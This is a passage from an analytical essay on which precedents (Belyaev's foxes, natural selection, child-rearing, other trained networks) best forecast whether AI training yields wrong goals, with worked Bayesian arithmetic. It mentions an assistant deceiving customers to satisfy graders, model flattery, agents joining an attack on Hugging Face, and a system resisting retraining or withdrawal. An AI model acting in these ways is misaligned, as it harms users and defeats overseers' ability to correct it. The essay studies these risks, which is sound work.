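If the parents score 2 points above average for tameness and h² is 0.35, their offspring will average 0.7 points above. Other traits change too, because the same genes affect several of them. When a breeder selects on trait X, the expected change in another trait Y is

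change in Y = R × (genetic covariance of X and Y) / (genetic variance of X)

A breeder who has never measured Y has no estimate of the covariance, so the change in Y comes as a surprise.

The best-known experiment of this kind began in the 1950s, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to domesticate foxes. His team selected young fur-farm foxes only for measured tameness. *Human Social Evolution* reports that the team bred from about the tamest 10 percent of each generation. Most of the original foxes had feared or threatened people, but their descendants sought people out. Within six generations, according to *The domestication of the larynx*, some foxes also wagged their tails and had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails.

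The tamest grade of fox in the experiment whimpers for attention and licks its handlers. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that this grade made up 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent of the population by the time she wrote. Few other experiments come so close to measuring how often selection on behaviour produces the tendency the selector wanted. Belyaev and his colleagues also repeated the selection with wild-caught rats, and again got tamer animals with side effects they had not selected for.

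Researchers dispute what the side effects mean. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada. *Fear and Foxes* adds that some of their ancestors came from Prince Edward Island, where farmers wanted foxes that had beautiful fur and would reproduce in captivity. People had therefore been breeding these animals for about fifty years before Belyaev started. Lord and colleagues also looked in other domestic species for the supposed package of traits called the "domestication syndrome" and concluded that researchers had overstated it.

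Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that these criteria were too strict and excluded features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome*, answered that the evidence still fell short of proof. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a rival explanation.

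None of this casts much doubt on the foxes' tameness. But if Lord and colleagues are right, Belyaev was adjusting foxes that already lived among people, which is more like fine-tuning an existing model than training one from scratch. The popular lesson that selecting for one tendency brings a fixed set of others with it is the doubtful part of the result, so forecasters should be wary of it.

Researchers don't agree on what changes when an animal becomes tame, either. *Shared reproductive disruption* lists their suggestions, including less aggression, less fear of humans, a weaker response to stress of any kind and stronger social attachment. One researcher thought domestic animals might see and hear less well and so notice fewer threats. A fox that likes people and a fox that is slow to notice danger might both stay calm when a gloved hand enters the cage, but they could behave differently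 outside it, like the two billing assistants.

The main objection to using this class is that domestic animals never needed to share their owners' goals. A plough horse has no interest in a ploughed field. The farmer gets the work done with a harness and a fence, and can sell or slaughter a horse that won't cooperate. The class also includes only the successes. Jared Diamond counted 148 large plant-eating wild mammals in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) and found that people had domesticated only 14. So breeding is decent evidence that selection can produce a wanted behaviour while the breeder stays in control, but not that it produces an animal that can be trusted without that control.

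### Natural selection and human desires

Yudkowsky and Soares more often compare training with natural selection. Selection favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people want as many descendants as possible. They want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and sweet or fatty food. People later invented contraception and ice cream, and South Korean women now average fewer than one child each.

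The human case is enough to prove that strong selection for an outcome can produce minds that want something else, but one case is far too few to estimate how often this happens. Other species don't enlarge the sample, because an animal such as a beaver has no concept of genetic fitness and so could hardly have wanted it. Even the human case can be read in two ways. People want things other than genetic fitness, but there are more than eight billion of them, so the species has done very well so far by natural selection's measure.

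*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes a related argument about abilities, which holds that human abilities grew rapidly once brains could learn faster than genes could change, so AI abilities will do the same. Pope has also argued that evolution is a poor guide to the goals that deep learning produces, and he discusses ice cream in that argument.

In Pope's account, evolution shaped only the genes that set up the brain's wiring and inborn rewards, and each brain then learned from its own life. A person eats ice cream, gets a reward and becomes more inclined to eat it again. Anyone who had seen the record of rewards would have predicted this, so in Pope's view nothing generalised wrongly. He adds that modern people are new instances of a similar learner trained on different data, rather than ancient people moved to a new environment. On this view, an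 AI that acquired a bad habit in the same way would have shown it in training and been rewarded for it, and developers could stop rewarding it.

Developers also have much finer control over a network than evolution has over a brain. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at 2 bits each), too little to set each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually. Gradient descent can adjust every weight at every step. Developers also choose the examples, watch the results, relabel mistakes and train again, none of which evolution could do within a person's lifetime.

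Defenders of the comparison point out that selection and gradient descent have similar mathematics. Suppose the weights of many copies of a network mutate by small random amounts δ, with variance σ² for each weight, and copies leave offspring in proportion to their improvement. The improvement is roughly −∇L·δ, so the average inherited change is

average of (−∇L·δ)δ = −σ²∇L

This points in the same direction as a gradient step. The result is correct, but it helps the comparison less than it first appears to, because it assumes that mutations alter the weights themselves. Most mutations that affect behaviour instead alter the machinery that learns.

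A better reply is that developers may not keep their advantage. One commenter noted that once a system keeps learning after deployment, its developers choose the rule for rewards but no longer each reward, which puts them in the same position as evolution. Another answered that systems needn't learn during deployment, because engineers could log the events a system failed to predict and retrain it in batches. That seems practical for the billing company, though a competitor whose assistant learned continuously might do better.

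Pope's remedy of not rewarding bad actions also requires someone to recognise them. For example, graders who reward an assistant for satisfied customers don't see that it has talked one customer out of a valid claim. When a critic asked whether he was proposing to "use the true reward function", Pope said he wasn't proposing anything, only denying that the ice cream example illustrates a danger specific to AI training.

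*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope sets too high a standard for using a precedent. Almost every reference class would be discarded if it were enough to explain a precedent's mechanism and find that it doesn't apply directly to AI. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* criticises Pope's history. It considers misleading his claim that what animals learned in their lifetimes was lost when their generation died. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to crack nuts by watching their elders. This criticism weakens Pope's argument about leaps in ability more than his argument about goals. A moderate version of his position, that a rough precedent deserves less weight as researchers learn more about training itself, survives both criticisms.

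The biggest difference between evolution and training may be which concepts the learner has when selection begins. Our ancestors couldn't have wanted inclusive genetic fitness because they had no concept of it; the biologist W. D. Hamilton set it out in 1964. A language model learns a good deal about honesty and fair dealing from text before developers start rewarding its answers, so training could tie its behaviour to a concept it already has. Yudkowsky replies that teaching a system to predict something is different from making the system prefer it. Anthropic's experiment with ethical reflection suggests that developers can sometimes do both, but it didn't test whether the preference would survive strong pressure.

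### Child-rearing

Pope thinks forecasters should study how people learn within a lifetime. This reference class is very large, since billions of parents have tried to give their children good aims. Parents reward and punish behaviour and choose part of what a child sees. They have less control than a developer in most respects, since they can't inspect every experience, return a child to an earlier state or repeat the same childhood with different rewards.

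The best records come from twin studies. In 2015, Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues combined fifty years of these studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, many of whom took part in several studies. On average, genes accounted for about 49 percent of the variation in a trait, and the surroundings that twins shared, which include most of what parents do for all their children alike, accounted for about 17 percent. These figures suggest that parents are raising a child who already has many inherited tendencies. They don't show that upbringing is unimportant, because the traits were mostly medical, mental or physical rather than aims in life, and few of the families were extreme.

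An upbringing that works on a human child may have a different effect on another kind of learner. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son Donald, and treated the two as similarly as they could. After nine months Gua obeyed many spoken commands but had not learned to say any words, and Donald had started imitating her food bark. A neural network also differs from a child, since it starts from random weights with no inborn liking for company or approval.

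Learning from human writing may partly make up for a network's lack of inborn drives, though nobody yet knows how well. That writing also includes bad examples. In his interview with Kaplan, Mounk raised the possibility that models learn ideas from the many stories in their training data about machines seizing power.

Hanson uses whole generations as his cases in *AI is Acceleration*. He argues that descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, eventually become able to win most conflicts with them, and changed their values even when the ancestors disapproved, though the ancestors still made great sacrifices for them. He thinks much of the worry about AI is worry about the future in general, which AI may only bring sooner.

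If "wrong goal" means values that the makers would disapprove of, the chance is close to 100 percent on Hanson's record. If it means that the makers come to serious harm, the chance is much lower, since most people don't attack their parents. But children depend on their parents for years and then grow old themselves, so they have reasons to uphold customs that protect the old. To apply the lower chance to AI systems, a forecaster would need to show that they will have comparable reasons.

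Many people avoid heroin because they expect it to change what they want, even though they also expect to enjoy it. One commenter suggested to Pope's critics that a system with decent aims might similarly avoid experiences that would corrupt those aims, which gives some hope. But a system with a proxy goal might try to avoid the retraining meant to correct that goal, which would be dangerous.

### Trained networks as their own class

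The closest class is other trained networks. Their goals also arise through training, their developers have the same kinds of control, and new cases appear every month. If the billing company could find fifty assistants trained much like its own and learn what goals each one tended towards, it would have little reason to use evidence from foxes.

Networks from competent developers have clearly acquired tendencies nobody intended, such as the flattery in one version of GPT-4o and the goblins. We can't tell from the record how often this happens, because people hear about the failures that somebody noticed, and nobody has examined a representative sample of models with equal care. In many laboratory studies, the researchers also chose the conditions because they expected something to go wrong.

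Even a careful count would provide less information than it seemed to. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58 percent, joined in. But Kaplan described the agents as copies of one program, and METR found that they had been exchanging messages. The attack is therefore closer to one trial of whether a network attacks other people's computers than to 1,200 separate trials.

Different models from one laboratory have a milder form of the same problem, because they share methods, data and often staff. Suppose researchers examine n models, m from each laboratory, and score each model 1 for a wrong goal and 0 for a sound one. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. If the models were independent, the variance of the average score would be σ²/n. If any two models from the same laboratory have correlation ρ, each shares some of its variation with m − 1 others, and the variance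 of the average rises to

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An independent sample of size k would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would carry the same information:

k = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40 models from 5 laboratories, m is 8. If ρ is 0.8, the 40 models are equivalent to 40/6.6, or about 6, independent ones. All these numbers are invented, since nobody has measured ρ for learned goals. The last column below shows the approximate highest rate of wrong goals that would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with finding all 40 models sound.

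| Correlation within a laboratory (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent models | Upper limit on the rate of wrong goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Laboratories also resemble one another. They use similar architectures and much of the same text, and researchers move between them. If models from different laboratories have a correlation τ, the bracket gains another term:

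k = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)τ)

When τ is only 0.2, the 40 models count as about 3 independent ones. Adding more laboratories of the same kind could not raise k above 1/τ, which is 5.

Correlation between a laboratory's models makes the class as a whole harder to learn about, but it makes the laboratory's last model a better guide to its next. Suppose a fifth of all models have wrong goals (p = 0.2) and the correlation ρ is 0.8. The chance that a laboratory's next model has a wrong goal is then p + ρ(1 − p), or 84 percent, if its previous model had one, and p(1 − ρ), or 4 percent, if it didn't. A company that has established what its current assistant aims at therefore knows a lot about a successor trained in the same way.

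That stops being true if the successor differs in a way that affects the goal or makes it matter more. People could withdraw almost all the models in the record, and earlier ones could do little except answer questions. A forecaster worried about a system that could prevent its own withdrawal would want statistics on such systems, but there are no known cases. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics therefore leads back to the models people could withdraw. The dispute is about whether goals carry over from those models to systems that could prevent their own withdrawal.

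### What the choice of class costs

Suppose two engineers at the billing company have to estimate the chance that the assistant has a wrong goal. One starts from dogs and horses, which mostly turned out well for their owners, and says 5 percent. Her colleague starts from natural selection and says 40 percent. They then run some tests whose results are 20 times as likely if the assistant has the intended goal as if it has the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a wrong goal fall as follows:

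- from 5/95 to 5/1,900, a chance of about 0.3 percent
- from 40/60 to 40/1,200, a chance of about 3.2 percent

If the company releases products when this chance is below 1 percent, one engineer would release the assistant and the other would hold it back, even though they agree about every test result.

More testing can settle the matter if the tests distinguish the goals well. If an assistant with the wrong goal fails half the time, four or five passes give her evidence of about 20 to 1. The colleague, who uses a more pessimistic class, needs about 253 to 1 to reach 0.3 percent, which takes eight passes, three or four more than she needs. If an assistant with the wrong goal fails only one test in a hundred, she needs about 300 passes and he needs about 550.

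If the results are equally likely under both goals, the estimates stay at 5 and 40 percent however many tests the company runs, so the answer depends entirely on the choice of class. People argue so much about classes for very powerful systems because tests that can distinguish between goals are hardest to design for those systems.

The company could also average the classes instead of choosing one. If it gives each class equal weight, its estimate starts at 22.5 percent and falls to about 1.4 percent after the 20-to-1 evidence. The decision then doesn't depend entirely on one engineer's favourite comparison, but setting the weights still requires a judgement about which class is closer.

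### Past frequencies against causal models

Hanson prefers to start from historical precedent. His reference class for advanced AI is the few times when the world economy moved to much faster growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky and Soares start from a causal model of how training produces goals and what a capable system would do with them. They think a new kind of thing can behave unlike any precedent if its causes are different.

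There is a good case for predicting from how often similar cases had a given outcome. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes assembling a team to write a textbook for Israeli schools. Based on their plans and progress, the members estimated that they needed about two more years. One of them then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The members' detailed knowledge of their own project had led them to underestimate the time it would take.

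But a causal model sometimes does well when no useful record exists. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. With no earlier nuclear explosions to consult, they calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and they were right. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. They made this error even though their theory was far better than any current theory of learned goals.

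Yudkowsky has complained since at least 2012 about "reference class tennis", in which each person cites a favourite class to end the discussion, even though the new thing differs more from the members of that class than they differ from one another. His examples include Hanson's economic revolutions and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's trends in computing power. A critic replied that anyone who refuses to choose a reference class is still using one, because they are putting AI among the things that people predict best by working through the details and ignoring precedent. That class has its own record, which includes Kahneman's textbook, a project that took far longer than its team predicted.

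Each side accuses the other of choosing classes to suit its conclusions, with some justification. Hanson compares AI with growth that people survived, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with space probes and reactors. Such comparisons can shift opinions. LawAI cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to remedies like those of public health. A majority in both groups still favoured policing.

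Motives are hard to prove, and a class chosen for a bad reason may still be a good one, so it is more useful to ask what else the class predicts. One critic of the evolution comparison asked whether it had any predictive power "apart from doom". Its defenders could cite the agent that learned to run to the wall because the coin was usually there, and so acquired something correlated with the intended goal. Breeding would suggest unselected extras, such as goblins, and learning within a lifetime would suggest flattery from a model that users reward for pleasing them. Each comparison fits some known case, but such a fit is easy to find afterwards. It would be much stronger evidence if supporters of each comparison wrote down predictions for the next ten models and someone checked them.

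The two methods, citing precedents and modeling causes, also depend on each other more than the argument suggests. Hanson estimates that a sudden AI takeover has much less than a 1 percent chance by multiplying the chances of several unlikely steps, which is causal modeling. Counting economic transitions couldn't produce a figure that low. If humanity survived two of them, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 4 chance of not surviving the next. Yudkowsky and Soares use natural selection as a precedent to make their causal model of training more believable.

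Kaplan has even less of a record to support his confidence. He told Mounk that extinction through AI was a "made-up risk" and ranked it with aliens landing tomorrow. The many days that have passed without aliens landing are evidence about tomorrow, but there is no similar record for AI because people haven't yet lived with a machine much more capable than themselves.

How sure can anyone be about systems that nobody has built? Suppose a causal model gives a catastrophe probability c, and there is a chance w that the model is badly wrong, in which case the forecaster would fall back on some other figure b. The overall estimate is

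(1 − w)·c + w·b

Suppose b is 30 percent and has a weight, w, of 10 percent, with the remaining weight on the forecaster's own model. A pessimist whose model gives 99 percent should estimate 92 percent. An optimist whose model gives 0.5 percent should estimate about 3.5 percent, seven times the model's figure. To keep the estimate below 1 percent, the optimist would need w to be under about 1.7 percent. The pessimist would need a similarly low w to stay above 98 percent. Neither can yet justify trusting a model that much, because nobody has a long record of correctly predicting learned goals before checking them.

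The next version of the billing assistant is easier to predict. If it uses the same methods and does the same work, the company can base its estimate on the record of its predecessors and a rough understanding of what changed, then correct the estimate a few months later. For a system with new powers that its owners could not withdraw, there are no relevant frequencies and the causal models have barely been tested, so an estimate close to 0 or 100 percent mostly reflects how much the forecaster trusts one model.
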